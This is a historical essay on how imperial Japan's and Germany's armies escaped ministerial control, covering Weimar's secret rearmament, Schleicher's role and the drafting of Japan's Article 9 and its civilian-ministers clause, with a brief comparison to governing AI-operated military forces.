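# Constitutional remedies for independent military command in postwar Japan and Germany, and their use for AI-operated forces

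## The problem the postwar constitutions had to solve

Civilian control of the military is the rule that elected or appointed civilians, not officers, decide whether and how a state uses armed force. In law it depends on who holds command authority, the power to give the armed forces binding orders. In Britain, France and the United States before the First World War, a cabinet or an elected president held that power. The German Empire (1871–1918) and the Empire of Japan, under its 1889 constitution, gave it to the monarch. Generals in both countries came to exercise it in the monarch's name, often against the wishes of his ministers.

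Both empires ended in defeat, and the people who wrote the next constitutions tried to put the armed forces under the control of ministers and parliament. Germany's first attempt, the Weimar constitution of 1919, moved supreme command from the emperor to an elected president but failed to bring the army under control. Its second is based on the Basic Law of 1949, the constitution of the Federal Republic of Germany (West Germany until 1990), to which parliament added rules for a new army in 1956. Japan's present constitution, in force since 1947, renounces armed forces in Article 9 and requires every minister to be a civilian in Article 66. This report uses "safeguard" for any such rule, and for any office or practice meant to keep a force under civilian direction.

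Germany's parliament was the Reichstag until 1945, and the Federal Republic's is the Bundestag. The Reichswehr (1919 to 1935) succeeded the imperial army, and the Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 soldiers and 15,000 sailors. The Wehrmacht replaced it in 1935 and lasted until 1945, and West Germany founded the Bundeswehr in 1955. Japan's parliament has been the Diet throughout. Its lower house is the House of Representatives, and its upper house was the House of Peers until 1947 and has been the House of Councillors since. Japan had the Imperial Army and Navy until 1945 and has had the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) since 1954.

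### How command escaped the ministers

Article 11 of Japan's 1889 constitution reads in full: "The Emperor has the supreme command of the Army and Navy" (translation from the National Diet Library's *The Constitution of the Empire of Japan*). Article 12 also gave him power over their organisation and peacetime strength. Article 55 made ministers responsible for advising the emperor, and required a minister to countersign every law, ordinance and rescript on affairs of state. On its face, Article 55 could have covered military orders too.

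In practice, however, the armed forces treated operations as the emperor's own affair, on which the chiefs of the general staffs, not the cabinet, advised him. This doctrine, called the independence of supreme command, was older than the constitution. The army had set up a general staff separate from its ministry in 1878. *Gold-Eating Monsters*, a historical study of the system, starts from those reforms and describes forces independent of every civilian institution except the throne.

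Germany's constitution was just as plain as Japan's, with Article 63 placing the whole land army under the emperor's command in war and peace and Article 53 doing the same for the navy (*Constitution of the German Empire*, German History in Documents and Images). The chancellor ran foreign and domestic policy but could hardly influence the military, the historian Lukas Grawe writes in *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2020). In wartime the chief of the Prussian General Staff issued operational orders in the emperor's name. No committee above the chancellor and the generals could settle their disputes, so the emperor had to do it himself.

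Direct access to the monarch maintained the military's independence in daily practice. An officer who could see the monarch alone could ask for a decision without first persuading the prime minister. In *The Military Domination of Japan and Preparations for War*, a chapter of its 1948 judgment, the Allied tribunal that tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo wrote that the war and navy ministers could approach the emperor on an equal footing with the prime minister, and that the chiefs of staff answered directly to the emperor. In Germany, the head of the Military Cabinet, which handled officers' careers, also had direct access to the monarch.

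Japan then added its own rule that only active-duty officers could serve as army and navy ministers. The historian Jansen traces it to Yamagata Aritomo, a general who became prime minister for the second time in 1898 and secured an imperial ordinance establishing the rule. He wanted to keep political parties from controlling governments. Japan dropped the rule in 1913 and restored it in 1936. *The Soldier's Paths toward Public Administration in Modern Japan* (Shimizu, 2013) describes this history and the independence of supreme command as the two things people first associate with the prewar system. The political thinker Yoshino Sakuzo called the result "dual government".

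Five faults in these arrangements matter for what came afterwards.

### Fault 1: command outside the cabinet

A cabinet in this position can be responsible for foreign policy while the army pursues a different one. In September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, Japan's garrison in Manchuria, were preparing to seize the region. The emperor told the war minister to stop the plan. According to the tribunal, the general who carried the written order to Manchuria seems to have deliberately withheld it until the attack had begun. Prime Minister Wakatsuki ordered the army not to widen the fighting, and his cabinet resolved that Japan had no territorial aims in Manchuria, but the army kept advancing. Wakatsuki resigned in December, admitting that his cabinet could not control the army.

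It was also unclear where command ended. On the usual reading, the cabinet advised the emperor on the size of the forces and the general staffs ran operations. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi signed the London naval treaty of 1930, which limited Japan's cruisers, destroyers and submarines, his opponents said he had infringed the emperor's power of command by signing without the naval general staff's consent, which a regulation required for decisions on the fleet's size. Hamaguchi held firm and won, but a right-wing gunman shot him that November and he died the next year.

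German chancellors had a similar problem with war plans. Before 1914 the General Staff hid from Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg its plan to take the Belgian city of Liège by surprise, and it drew up no plan for deploying in any direction but west. In July 1917 its leaders, Hindenburg and Ludendorff, threatened to resign unless the emperor dismissed Bethmann Hollweg, who was out of office within a day. A reform of October 1918 placed the military under the civilian government, but revolution ended the empire a few days later.

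Civilian leaders who wanted to stop the generals seem to have had no reliable legal means of doing so, but it is easy to blame too much on this fault. Sondhaus (2015), in *Civilian and Military Power*, finds that civilians led the decisions for war in 1914 in all the great powers, including Germany. According to *Gold-Eating Monsters*, the prerogative of supreme command became a bogeyman in postwar Japan, blamed for every disaster since the early Meiji period.

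### Fault 2: officers holding ministries

The active-duty rule gave the Japanese army a veto over governments. A cabinet could not exist without an army minister, so it fell if the minister resigned and the army recommended nobody to replace him. In late 1912 Army Minister Uehara demanded two new divisions and resigned after his colleagues voted against them. The National Diet Library's *The Issue of Increasing the Army by Two Divisions* records that the army put forward no successor and that Prime Minister Saionji's government resigned on 5 December.

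The army could block even a general from forming a government. In January 1937 the emperor ordered General Ugaki Kazushige to form one. Many in the army distrusted his links with the political parties and big business, and its three top officers agreed not to recommend an army minister. Ugaki gave up within five days. According to the National Diet Library's *Stillbirth of the UGAKI Cabinet*, the military learned from this what the rule could do and used it often afterwards.

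Officers commonly served as ministers in other countries too. Sondhaus notes that the war and navy ministers of France and Italy were almost always serving officers, and both countries kept civilians in ultimate control. Britain and the United States appointed civilians. Having officers as ministers was therefore probably not enough to cause Japan's problem. Japan differed because its army could leave the minister's post empty.

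Serving officers also moved into civilian departments below ministerial rank. An 1888 ordinance had required an officer who took a full-time civil post to transfer to the reserve. According to Shimizu, exceptions began in 1913 and 1914 and widened through new bureaus for aviation, resources, Manchuria and economic planning. He finds that by the late 1930s it was ordinary for active officers to work in the civil service.

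### Fault 3: a parliament without information or a hold on spending

Both parliaments had some power over the military because they voted on its funding. Japan's Diet had to consent to the annual budget, but under Article 67 it needed the government's agreement to reject or reduce established spending based on the emperor's powers, which included setting the size of the army. If the Diet passed no budget, Article 71 let the government use the previous year's. The Diet could therefore refuse an increase in military spending, but it could hardly force a cut by itself.

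The Reichstag approved the army's funds five years at a time, Sondhaus reports, and the navy laws bound it for longer. They required the navy to replace each old warship after a fixed number of years with one of current design. The navy could thus "replace" ironclads as small as 3,000 tons with battleships of more than 20,000 tons without another vote by the deputies.

Deputies also knew very little. Neither constitution gave parliament an inspector of the forces or a right to see war plans, and in Germany even the chancellor did not see all of them. The emperor declared war with the chancellor and the Federal Council, the chamber of the German states, and the Reichstag had no vote. It did have to approve the war loans. On 4 August 1914 it approved them unanimously and also handed part of its lawmaking power to the Federal Council. According to 1914-1918-online, a refusal would have ended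 the war before it started. Weak law was therefore only part of this fault, because the deputies also gave up their strongest power.

### Fault 4: an officer corps that chose and judged its own members

A minister who cannot promote, remove or punish officers has little means of enforcing orders. In Germany, the emperor's Military Cabinet, made up of officers, decided important army appointments independently of the war ministry. In Japan, officers influenced even the choice of war minister. When Inukai became prime minister in December 1931, General Abe was the candidate for the post. Young officers objected that Abe had no sympathy for their feelings, and Inukai appointed the man they preferred, General Araki.

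The government's inability to discipline the military was the more serious problem. In June 1928 members of the Kwantung Army murdered Chang Tso-lin, the Chinese commander in Manchuria, with whom Prime Minister Tanaka was then negotiating. Tanaka tried to have them disciplined but failed, because the General Staff resisted and the war minister took its side. In 1935 an officer killed General Nagata, head of the army's Military Affairs Bureau, in Nagata's office. Prime Minister Okada could not look into the crime because the army ran the investigation and would not let him or the cabinet interfere.

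These cases come from the tribunal, whose job was to determine individual guilt, and its account of a steady military rise to power may be simpler than what happened. Okada's testimony that he was helpless is harder to discount because he was describing his own time in office.

### Fault 5: obedience owed to a person instead of to law

Article 64 of the German constitution bound all troops to obey the emperor's commands unconditionally, with no exception for unlawful ones, and required their oath to include this duty. In Japan, Araki told the public in 1933 that the army was the Emperor's Army and would fight anyone who opposed its efforts to spread the "Imperial Way".

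When an army is bound to a person, other people can claim to know what that person wants. On 26 February 1936 twenty-two officers and some 1,400 men seized the centre of government in Tokyo and held it for three and a half days, killing the finance minister and the keeper of the privy seal. They belonged to a faction that called for direct action in the emperor's name. The emperor's actual wishes could count for much less, as the undelivered order of 1931 had shown. In 1937 Ugaki wrote to the throne to decline the premiership and complained that "Your Majesty's Army" had obstructed the emperor's order.

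### The later safeguards

The postwar rules address each of these faults, though no drafter worked from such a list and several rules address more than one fault. Sometimes a rule's place in the text reflects the change. Article 65a of the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2012), on command of the armed forces, is in the chapter on the federal government, among the articles on the chancellor and ministers.

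| Fault | Japan | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Command outside the cabinet | Ban on armed forces (Article 9); prime minister commands the SDF for the cabinet | Defence minister commands, or the chancellor in wartime (Article 65a); no independent general staff; integration into NATO |
| 2. Officers holding ministries | Civilians clause (Article 66); Internal Bureau, a civilian staff between minister and officers | Ministers may hold no other salaried office |
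| 3. Parliament without information or a hold on spending | Diet votes on the budget and on defence operations | Bundestag must consent to armed deployments; defence commissioner investigates for it |
| 4. Officers choosing and judging their own | Limits on rehiring imperial officers | Screening of senior applicants from the Wehrmacht |
| 5. Obedience to a person | Oath to observe the constitution and laws | Innere Führung, a leadership doctrine that binds soldiers to law and conscience |

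### Why compare them with AI-operated forces

An AI-operated force is one in which AI systems do much of the planning, commanding or fighting that soldiers used to do. This report compares such a force with those of Japan and Germany because both countries rebuilt their armed forces after ministers had lost control of them, and wrote down rules to prevent a repeat. Some of those rules concern offices and procedures, such as who may sign an order, whose consent it needs, and who may inspect. They might apply to a force of machines with little change. Others assume human soldiers, whom a board can question about their past and who can refuse an order on grounds of conscience. It is far from obvious what would replace those rules. The comparison is also looser because the generals had political ambitions and an AI system may have none. Fault 5 would remain, since a force that never refuses an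 order will also carry out unlawful ones.

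## The Weimar Reichswehr: secret rearmament and political power

The constitution of 1919 formally addressed most of the problems that had arisen under the emperor, but a general became chancellor in 1932, and in 1934 the army swore obedience to Hitler by name.

### The command articles

Article 47 of *The Reich Constitution of August 11th 1919 (Weimar Constitution) with Modifications* (1919) made the president, whom the voters elected for seven years, supreme commander of all the armed forces. That alone would have changed little, since a president can bypass his ministers as easily as an emperor can. Article 50 remedied this by making presidential orders, including military ones, invalid unless the chancellor or the responsible minister also signed them and so took responsibility for them. Under Article 54 the chancellor and ministers had to resign if the Reichstag withdrew its confidence,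 so the president's military orders needed the signature of someone answerable to parliament. Declaring war required an act of parliament, and under Article 176 soldiers swore their oath to the constitution.

A defence law of 1921 gave the Reichswehr minister command authority under the president. Below the minister, it put a general, titled chief of the army command, in charge of the army and an admiral in charge of the navy. The law also took away soldiers' right to vote, to try to keep party politics out of the armed forces.

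The president's other powers could make the countersignature worth little. He could appoint and dismiss the chancellor (Article 53) and dissolve the Reichstag (Article 25). In an emergency he could use the army to restore order and suspend seven basic rights (Article 48). These powers had limits: he had to report emergency measures to the Reichstag at once and withdraw them if it demanded this, and an election had to follow a dissolution within sixty days. But a president who combined all three powers could appoint a chancellor without a majority, let him legislate by decree, and dissolve the Reichstag when it objected. The minister who was supposed to check the president's orders by countersigning them would then owe his job to the president.

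The Treaty of Versailles dissolved the Great General Staff, forbade Germany to re-create it in any form, and capped the number of army officers at 4,000. The army evaded the ban on a general staff almost at once. In October 1919 it opened the Truppenamt (Troop Office), first led by Major General Hans von Seeckt, which did the general staff's planning under that name until 1935, when the army restored the old one. Foreign powers had imposed the ban, and the German ministers who would have had to enforce it mostly resented the treaty as much as the officers did. The Bundeswehr also has no independent general staff, but its own government chose that arrangement.

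### What the Kapp Putsch revealed

In March 1920 General Lüttwitz, the senior commander in Berlin, refused an order to disband a volunteer naval brigade. On the night of 12 March, Reichswehr minister Gustav Noske asked his generals to defend the government quarter against the brigade. General Reinhardt, the chief of the army command, was willing, but nearly all the others, including Seeckt, advised against it. (Seeckt's famous line that Reichswehr does not fire on Reichswehr may be a later invention.) On 13 March the brigade marched into the city and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a Prussian official, as chancellor. The ministers fled, but a general strike and civil servants' refusal to work for Kapp ended the coup in four days.

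Most of the army neither joined the putsch nor obeyed its minister, but waited to see who would win. Afterwards Noske lost his post, Reinhardt resigned, and Seeckt, who had advised against resisting the putsch, became chief of the army command. The government could not be strict with the army because it needed its help again within days. In the Ruhr, the Social Democrats had lost control of the strike, which had grown, according to Kolb and Pyta's *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter den Regierungen Papen und Schleicher*, into an armed rising for a dictatorship of the proletariat.

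Because of the putsch, the army lost the standing it had regained after the revolution as the state's protection against Bolshevism, according to *Das Krisenjahr 1923* (1980), a collection of documents on the army and domestic politics. The army saw the crisis of 1923 as a chance to win that standing back. French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, the currency had collapsed, and President Friedrich Ebert used Article 48 to give executive power first to Reichswehr minister Otto Gessler and then, in November, to Seeckt.

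Seeckt's loyalty was doubtful. In early November he wrote to Gustav von Kahr, who was ruling Bavaria under emergency powers, that the army must not have to fight people who shared its views for the sake of a government alien to it. He meant Gustav Stresemann's cabinet, which he was serving. Still, in February 1924 he gave back his own emergency powers, which had given him more power over Germany than any general had held since 1918.

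### Hidden soldiers and hidden weapons

Because the treaty limited the army to 100,000 soldiers, Seeckt set up the "Black Reichswehr" in 1921 to guard the eastern border. Its members were officially civilian labourers in squads attached to regular units, but the army trained, fed and commanded them. At its peak it had perhaps 50,000 to 80,000 men. Some of them murdered people they suspected of informing. On 1 October 1923 one of its organisers, Major Buchrucker, tried to start a coup from the fortress of Küstrin, and the regular army had to put it down and dissolve the squads. Keeping these men off the army's official rolls had made them harder for both ministers and the army itself to control.

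The army took its banned weapons abroad because they were harder to hide than men. It negotiated with Soviet Russia from 1921, and over the decade it ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a testing ground for poison gas, while the Junkers company built aircraft outside Moscow. Ordinary trade also grew, with Germany's share of Soviet imports rising from 25 per cent in 1921 to 32.7 per cent in 1922, according to Speidel's *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953). Joseph Wirth, chancellor in those years, supported the contacts, but the army did not disclose its secret programmes to the full cabinet until 1926.

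The public found out the same year. In September 1926, three Soviet freighters delivered to Germany over 300,000 artillery shells that the army command had ordered in 1923. One ship unloaded at Stettin, where the police chief, who was supposed to shield the delivery, instead passed the details to the Social Democratic press. The *Manchester Guardian* reported the story on 3 December, and the party newspaper *Vorwärts* followed two days later.

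On 16 December the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann told the Reichstag about the Reichswehr's dealings with the Red Army and how it exceeded its limit of 100,000 men, according to the chronology *December 1926*. Press Association's *German Politics*, a dispatch from Berlin, reported shouts of "knave" and "traitor" and a walkout by the Nationalists. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx declined to answer, saying that the details concerned past events. Wirth defended the measures on the Polish border. The next day the Reichstag voted no confidence and the government resigned, according to Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926).

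The Reichstag brought down the cabinet after a deputy exposed the army's secret rearmament, but it did not get a different policy. Marx formed another government in January 1927, this time with the Nationalists, and it kept silent about the army's forbidden activities. Gessler stayed on as minister.

The navy's own scandal came to light that summer. Captain Walter Lohmann, head of its transport department, had managed its secret funds since 1923. About 10 million gold marks came from money the cabinet had set aside for resistance in the Ruhr. Lohmann put the funds into front companies for fast motorboats (Trayag) and naval flying (Severa), and into a submarine design office in The Hague (IvS). He also bought into a bank, a bacon business and a film company, Phoebus, hoping for profits and cover. Phoebus went bankrupt, and in August 1927 the *Berliner Tageblatt* traced its money back to the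 navy. Losses came to about 26 million Reichsmarks, and the Reichstag had not knowingly voted any of that money for these purposes. Gessler and Lohmann left their posts in January 1928, and the navy's chief, Admiral Zenker, left in September.

### How ministers became part of the secret

The records of Prussia, by far the largest German state and one with a Social Democratic government, indicate that civilian officials knew of the army's secret rearmament. Bergien (2008), in *Staat im Staate*, used the files of a provincial governor in the east to trace how they cooperated with it.

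Carl Severing, Prussia's interior minister, wanted civilians to have more influence over the border militia, which the army recruited mainly from the political right. On 30 June 1923 he and Gessler agreed on guidelines under which Prussian officials would work closely with the army. In return, the army would stop working with right-wing paramilitary groups and would store its surplus weapons only on its own premises, instead of in the barns, attics and church towers it had been using. But Gessler resisted precise terms and left the details to agreements between provincial governors and district commanders.

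Those agreements gave back much of what Severing had won. The Brandenburg agreement allowed lists of volunteers by name, which the guidelines forbade. The guidelines also forbade army support for private youth training, which another province promised to promote. Even in Pomerania, where the governor was a liberal from a Jewish family and the general a monarchist, the two men signed a text declaring that border defence needed measures beyond the guidelines. When senior Prussian officials discussed the drafts in October 1923, they asked only to remove a promise to deny to the Allied inspectors that the preparations existed, because it went without saying and would look bad if an outsider read it.

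Severing would not sign the agreements. He had told his governors to put nothing in writing, and one of them noted in 1926 that the minister did not want to compromise himself. So nobody above the provincial governors was answerable for the policy, and the governors got little control in exchange. The general in Pomerania refused for years to show the governor his list of the army's civilian employees, though he had signed an agreement to do so.

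In 1928 the Social Democrat Hermann Müller became chancellor of a five-party coalition, with Severing as his interior minister. Wilhelm Groener, a retired general, had succeeded Gessler as defence minister and preferred to have the cabinet's approval. That October the cabinet accepted a secret armament programme, and a small committee that included the finance ministry and the Court of Audit checked the hidden spending. On 26 April 1929 the cabinet adopted new guidelines for the militia across Germany. By then the army planned to triple in size to 21 divisions on mobilisation. Bergien notes that Severing, not Groener, read the guidelines to the cabinet and answered questions.

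This was an improvement in one respect. Civilians now had a formal say in choosing the militia's members, and the army dropped plans for a civilian protection corps. But ministers had gained that influence by becoming accomplices in illegal rearmament, and after April 1929 they could hardly tell the Reichstag about it without accusing themselves. The command articles depended on responsibility to parliament, which meant little in a matter that ministers and generals were jointly hiding from it.

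The courts also punished journalists for revealing secret rearmament that the Reichstag was entitled to know about. In 1928 the supreme court sentenced two pacifist journalists, Berthold Jacob and Fritz Küster, to nine months for an article suggesting that illegal short-term volunteers had been among the soldiers who drowned in a river-crossing exercise. The judges rejected the argument that exposing illegal activity could never harm the country. In November 1931 the same court convicted Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, and the aviation writer Walter Kreiser of treason and betraying military secrets. They had reported that the army was building an air force, and each got 18 months. Kreiser fled to France, and Ossietzky served almost eight months in prison before an amnesty.

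### Schleicher from 1930 to January 1933

Kurt von Schleicher became a general without having commanded a battalion or a regiment, which was ordinarily required. From 1929 he headed the Ministeramt, the political office of the Reichswehr ministry. *Die Rolle der Persönlichkeit in der Krise der Weimarer Republik* (Eschenburg, 1961), an account by a political scientist who had known several of the people involved, describes the post as ranking beside the army and navy commands but having no authority over either. Schleicher's influence came from his contacts. Groener called him his adopted son and left most political business to him. Erwin Planck, an official in the chancellery, told him what the chancellor was planning. Schleicher had also served in the same regiment as Oskar von Hindenburg, the son and adjutant of President Paul von Hindenburg, the wartime field marshal elected in 1925.

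Access to the president mattered more after March 1930, when Müller's coalition broke up over unemployment insurance. Hindenburg, with Schleicher's encouragement, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor. From that autumn Brüning governed mainly by emergency decree. The Social Democrats tolerated him because they feared a right-wing dictatorship, but he could stay in office only as long as Hindenburg wanted him. Groener, the Reichswehr minister, could also report directly to Hindenburg without informing the cabinet, according to *Der neue Reichswehrminister Wilhelm Groener*, a note in German History in Documents and Images. This was much like the arrangement under the emperor, and it had returned without any change to the constitution.

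At first the four men worked well together, with Groener speaking for Brüning to Hindenburg and restraining Schleicher. But Groener remarried in 1930 and had a child so soon after the wedding that Hindenburg never forgave him. Schleicher began to advise the president directly.

The break came in April 1932, days after Hindenburg's re-election, when Groener, who was now also interior minister, banned the SA and SS, the Nazi Party's private armies. Hindenburg signed only because Brüning and Groener threatened to resign. General Hammerstein, the chief of the army command, and another general then took their objections directly to Hindenburg, bypassing their minister. Schleicher urged Admiral Raeder, the navy's chief, to do the same, but Raeder refused. The press printed a letter from Hindenburg that demanded a ban on the Reichsbanner, a republican veterans' league, and contained material from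 Groener's own ministry. After Groener defended the SA ban badly in the Reichstag on 10 May, Schleicher told him, also in Hammerstein's name, that he had to resign. Schleicher had in effect dismissed the minister he served under, although only the president could lawfully do so, on the chancellor's proposal.

Brüning was the next to fall. While Hindenburg spent two weeks at his estate in East Prussia, Brüning asked to visit, was refused and did not press the request. Schleicher kept in touch with Hindenburg by telephone. Schleicher also made a secret bargain with Hitler, who agreed to tolerate a new government for a time if it lifted the SA ban and dissolved the Reichstag. Schleicher chose Franz von Papen as the next chancellor and sent for him on 26 May, four days before Brüning resigned in an audience that lasted three and a half minutes. Schleicher himself became Reichswehr minister in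 Papen's cabinet. On 20 July 1932 Papen used Article 48 to depose the Prussian government, and a general took over executive power in Berlin. Severing, who was again Prussia's interior minister, gave up his office without a fight.

Papen had almost no support in the Reichstag. Kolb and Pyta explain that a cabinet without a majority to tolerate it could not let the Reichstag hold even one ordinary session, because the deputies might vote the cabinet out and cancel its decrees. It could dissolve every new Reichstag, which nobody could keep up for long, or postpone elections beyond the constitution's sixty-day limit, which was a plain breach. Schleicher at first kept postponement open as an option. Pyta records that on 13 September his aide, Lieutenant Colonel Eugen Ott, took legal advice on it from Carl Schmitt and two other professors of constitutional law. But a breach would work only if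 the army was ready to enforce it, so the army now had a veto over the government, much as Japan's army did when it refused to supply a minister.

Schleicher used that veto in December. On 25 and 26 November his ministry had brought nearly 60 officers and officials to Berlin for a war game on a state of emergency. The participants assumed that Social Democrats and Communists would call a general strike and that the Nazis might join it, as they had joined the Communists in a Berlin transport strike three weeks earlier. They also allowed for a Polish threat to East Prussia, which would tie down the troops there. They concluded that the army could not enforce a state of emergency for such an unpopular government without a bloodbath. On 1 December Hindenburg told Papen and Schleicher that he would reappoint Papen. The next day Ott presented the findings to the cabinet. He said that the army would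 obey any order but asked to be spared this one. Most ministers had already turned against Papen, and Hindenburg made Schleicher chancellor on 3 December.

Historians still disagree about whether the game was honest. The chronology *December 1932* calls the scenario unrealistic and interprets it as the army's way of showing that it had lost confidence in Papen. Kolb and Pyta think that goes too far, because three weeks later the army was still working with civilian ministries on measures against political strikes, which would have been odd if it had only wanted a pretext. They add that the officers probably overestimated the resistance, since the unions and the Social Democrats feared losing control of a general strike. The army's judgement seems to have been both sincere and very convenient for Schleicher. The dispute matters less for civilian control, because in either case the cabinet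 had only the army's assessment, and the minister who provided it was a rival of the chancellor.

Schleicher lasted eight weeks as chancellor. He tried to split the Nazi Party and failed. He then asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag without prompt elections, which he had helped to deny Papen. Meanwhile, Papen was secretly negotiating with Hitler, and Oskar von Hindenburg had changed sides. Schleicher resigned on 28 January 1933. Eschenburg thinks that Schleicher was probably the only man who could still have prevented Hitler's takeover, if Hindenburg had given him a free hand, but that his intrigues had left him without the trust of the president or the democratic parties.

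### Blomberg and the oath

On the morning of 30 January, Hindenburg swore in General Werner von Blomberg as Reichswehr minister before appointing Hitler chancellor. Article 53 allowed the president to appoint ministers only on the chancellor's proposal, and there was no chancellor yet. Hindenburg probably thought a general of his own choosing would keep the army out of Hitler's hands. The first two Reichswehr ministers under the constitution, Noske and Gessler, had been civilians, but nothing in the Weimar rules prevented a serving officer like Blomberg from holding the post.

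Blomberg proved more loyal to Hitler than to Hindenburg. In December 1933 a new oath to people and fatherland replaced the one to the constitution. On 30 June 1934 the SS murdered Schleicher and his wife during Hitler's purge of the SA, for which Blomberg publicly thanked Hitler. Hindenburg died on 2 August. Hitler took over the president's powers, including supreme command, and that same day Blomberg had the troops swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. The law authorising the new wording followed on 20 August. The imperial constitution had required the same kind of unconditional promise to the emperor. The later West German duty to refuse criminal orders is a direct reaction to such oaths.

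### Why the safeguards failed

Historians have blamed the constitution, the officers and the parties. Articles 25, 48 and 53 let the president detach the government from the Reichstag, which makes the constitution the easiest to blame, but Ebert held the same powers and used them to defend the republic. The countersignature could also work. In September 1926 Seeckt, the most powerful soldier in Germany, let a grandson of the last emperor take part in army exercises without asking the government. Gessler, a minister who answered to the Reichstag, insisted that Seeckt resign. Hindenburg disliked the decision but accepted the resignation in October.

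Older histories emphasized the officers' role. Gordon Craig's *The Politics of the Prussian Army* (1955) treated the republic's troubles as part of a long conflict between the army and constitutional government. Francis Carsten's *Reichswehr und Politik* (1964) established the view that the army rearmed independently of the republic's institutions. The Kapp Putsch and Schleicher's conduct in 1932 fit that view well, but the secret rearmament fits it much less well because so many civilians took part. Geyer's *Aufrüstung oder Sicherheit* (1980) suggests that they had to, because war had become an industrial activity that involved the whole of society and an army of 100,000 could not prepare for it alone. Geyer found a consensus between army leaders and parts of the civil administration, which Johannes Hürter's 1993 study of Groener as minister partly confirmed and partly qualified. Bergien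 goes further and describes rearmament as a project of the whole state.

Bergien's case is strong for the 1920s and for the eastern provinces, where fear of Poland was widespread, but it is weaker at explaining the republic's end. Hiding rifles from Allied inspectors did not mean an official agreed that a general should choose the chancellor. The officers were also divided. Raeder refused to go behind Groener's back, and Groener lost his post for banning the SA.

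The parties also played a part. Müller's cabinet was the last of the republic to be formed by democratic, parliamentary means, as Timm (1953) points out in *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der Großen Koalition im März 1930*. The coalition gave up office over unemployment contributions, although nobody had forced it out. From then on, the Reichstag had no chancellor of its own to set against Hindenburg's. But Schleicher and others around Hindenburg had been discussing a government without the Social Democrats well before the coalition broke, so the coalition's members knew that an alternative was waiting.

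These explanations can probably be distinguished by timing. The articles were the same in 1926 and 1932, and the officer corps had not become noticeably more hostile to the republic, but by 1932 the Reichswehr minister no longer needed the Reichstag. Gessler had been able to remove Seeckt in 1926, while Groener in 1932 did not ask Hindenburg to dismiss Schleicher, because he expected the president to refuse.

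## Japan's ban on armed forces and its requirement of civilian ministers

Japan's 1947 constitution, unlike Weimar's, keeps serving officers out of the cabinet. Article 66, paragraph 2, reads: "The Prime Minister and other Ministers of State must be civilians." Article 9 goes much further and abolishes the armed forces. Its first paragraph provides that "the Japanese people forever renounce war as a sovereign right of the nation" and also renounce the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. Its second paragraph provides that "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential ..." and that the state has no right of belligerency.

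The requirement that ministers be civilians would be unnecessary if Japan had no soldiers. The constitution includes it because the Allies doubted that the ban on armed forces would hold.

### A precaution against a future army

American officials wanted civilian ministers before Article 9 was drafted. In *Telegram Received From*, a cable to Tokyo, US Secretary of State Byrnes (1945) asked for civilians to be in charge of any armed forces the Allies might later permit, and for an end to officers' direct access to the throne.

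The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System* (January 1946) turned this into American policy. The committee blamed the forces' independence on supreme command, direct access to the emperor and the active-duty rule for ministers. It wanted a cabinet answerable to the Diet, a Diet with full power over the budget, an emperor without military authority, and ministers who were civilians "in all cases". The committee expected the military's influence to disappear along with the armed forces, but still advised making the civilian requirement permanent.

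The Japanese government planned to keep only the armed forces needed for peace and order in the country, and to put them under the command of ministers answerable to the Diet. The *Proposed Revision of the Army and Navy Provisions in the Constitution*, which explained the plan, traced the "disastrous abuses of the past" to military command being outside the government. The plan was never tried, because General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, rejected the government's outline of a constitution at the start of February 1946 and told his own staff to write one. West Germany adopted much the same remedy ten years later.

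MacArthur gave the drafters three points to follow. One, reprinted in *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?*, was that Japan should renounce war "even for preserving its own security". Article 9 left out that phrase, and the omission later gave Japanese governments some room in interpreting the article. MacArthur said afterwards that Prime Minister Shidehara had suggested renouncing war, but Shidehara's successor, Yoshida Shigeru, said the idea was entirely MacArthur's.

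MacArthur's staff finished the draft constitution in about a week. None of them was an expert in constitutional law, according to Ishizuka's *Constitutional Reform in Japan* (2019), and the Japanese government had almost no means of refusing the draft. Voters never approved the constitution in a referendum. The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee had warned MacArthur to order reforms only as a last resort, because the Japanese would be less likely to support changes they knew the Allies had imposed. Critics have cited the constitution's origin as an argument against it ever since.

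MacArthur may have hurried because the Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven Allied countries that included China and the Soviet Union, was about to gain a say over the constitution. On 2 July 1946 the commission unanimously adopted its *Basic Principles for a New Japanese Constitution*, which required a prime minister and ministers "all of whom shall be civilians". According to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries*, the commission had based these principles on the American paper of January, and MacArthur had no objection to them.

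When MacArthur raised the civilian-minister requirement with Yoshida on 19 August, Yoshida's government objected that the rule made sense only if Japan had soldiers, and that Article 9 was going to abolish them. Occupation headquarters agreed to leave the clause out.

Five days later the House of Representatives passed the draft with an amendment by a subcommittee under Ashida Hitoshi, which had added the words "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" to the ban on armed forces. Until then the ban had no stated purpose, and so no obvious exceptions. After the Ashida amendment, a lawyer could argue that the aim was to stop Japan from using force in international disputes, and that an army kept purely for self-defence was therefore lawful.

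The Far Eastern Commission noticed the new words, and on 21 September its Chinese delegation warned that Japan might form an army under "pretexts such as self-defense", according to the National Diet Library. Ogi's *戦後日本における〈文民統制〉の形成* (2021), a study of how civilian control took shape in postwar Japan, reports that the members also discussed whether serving officers might then become army and navy ministers again. Headquarters gave Yoshida the demand for civilian ministers on 23 September, and the Commission made it formal two days later in *Further Policies relating to a New Japanese Constitution* (1946).

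By then the lower house had voted, and the government did not want to withdraw the bill and start again. A minister, Uehara Etsujirō, asked the chief secretary of the House of Peers, Kobayashi Jirō, to arrange for the clause to appear as the Peers' own amendment.

They still had to translate "civilian", for which Japanese had no word. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal office, proposed a phrase meaning people with no career as military officers, and by "military officers" it meant professional soldiers. Kobayashi thought this was unfair to the youngest officers, because a man who had left the academy and become a second lieutenant just as the war ended could never be a minister, even thirty years later. He felt that preventing this would be the last service to the state by the House of Peers, which was soon to be abolished.

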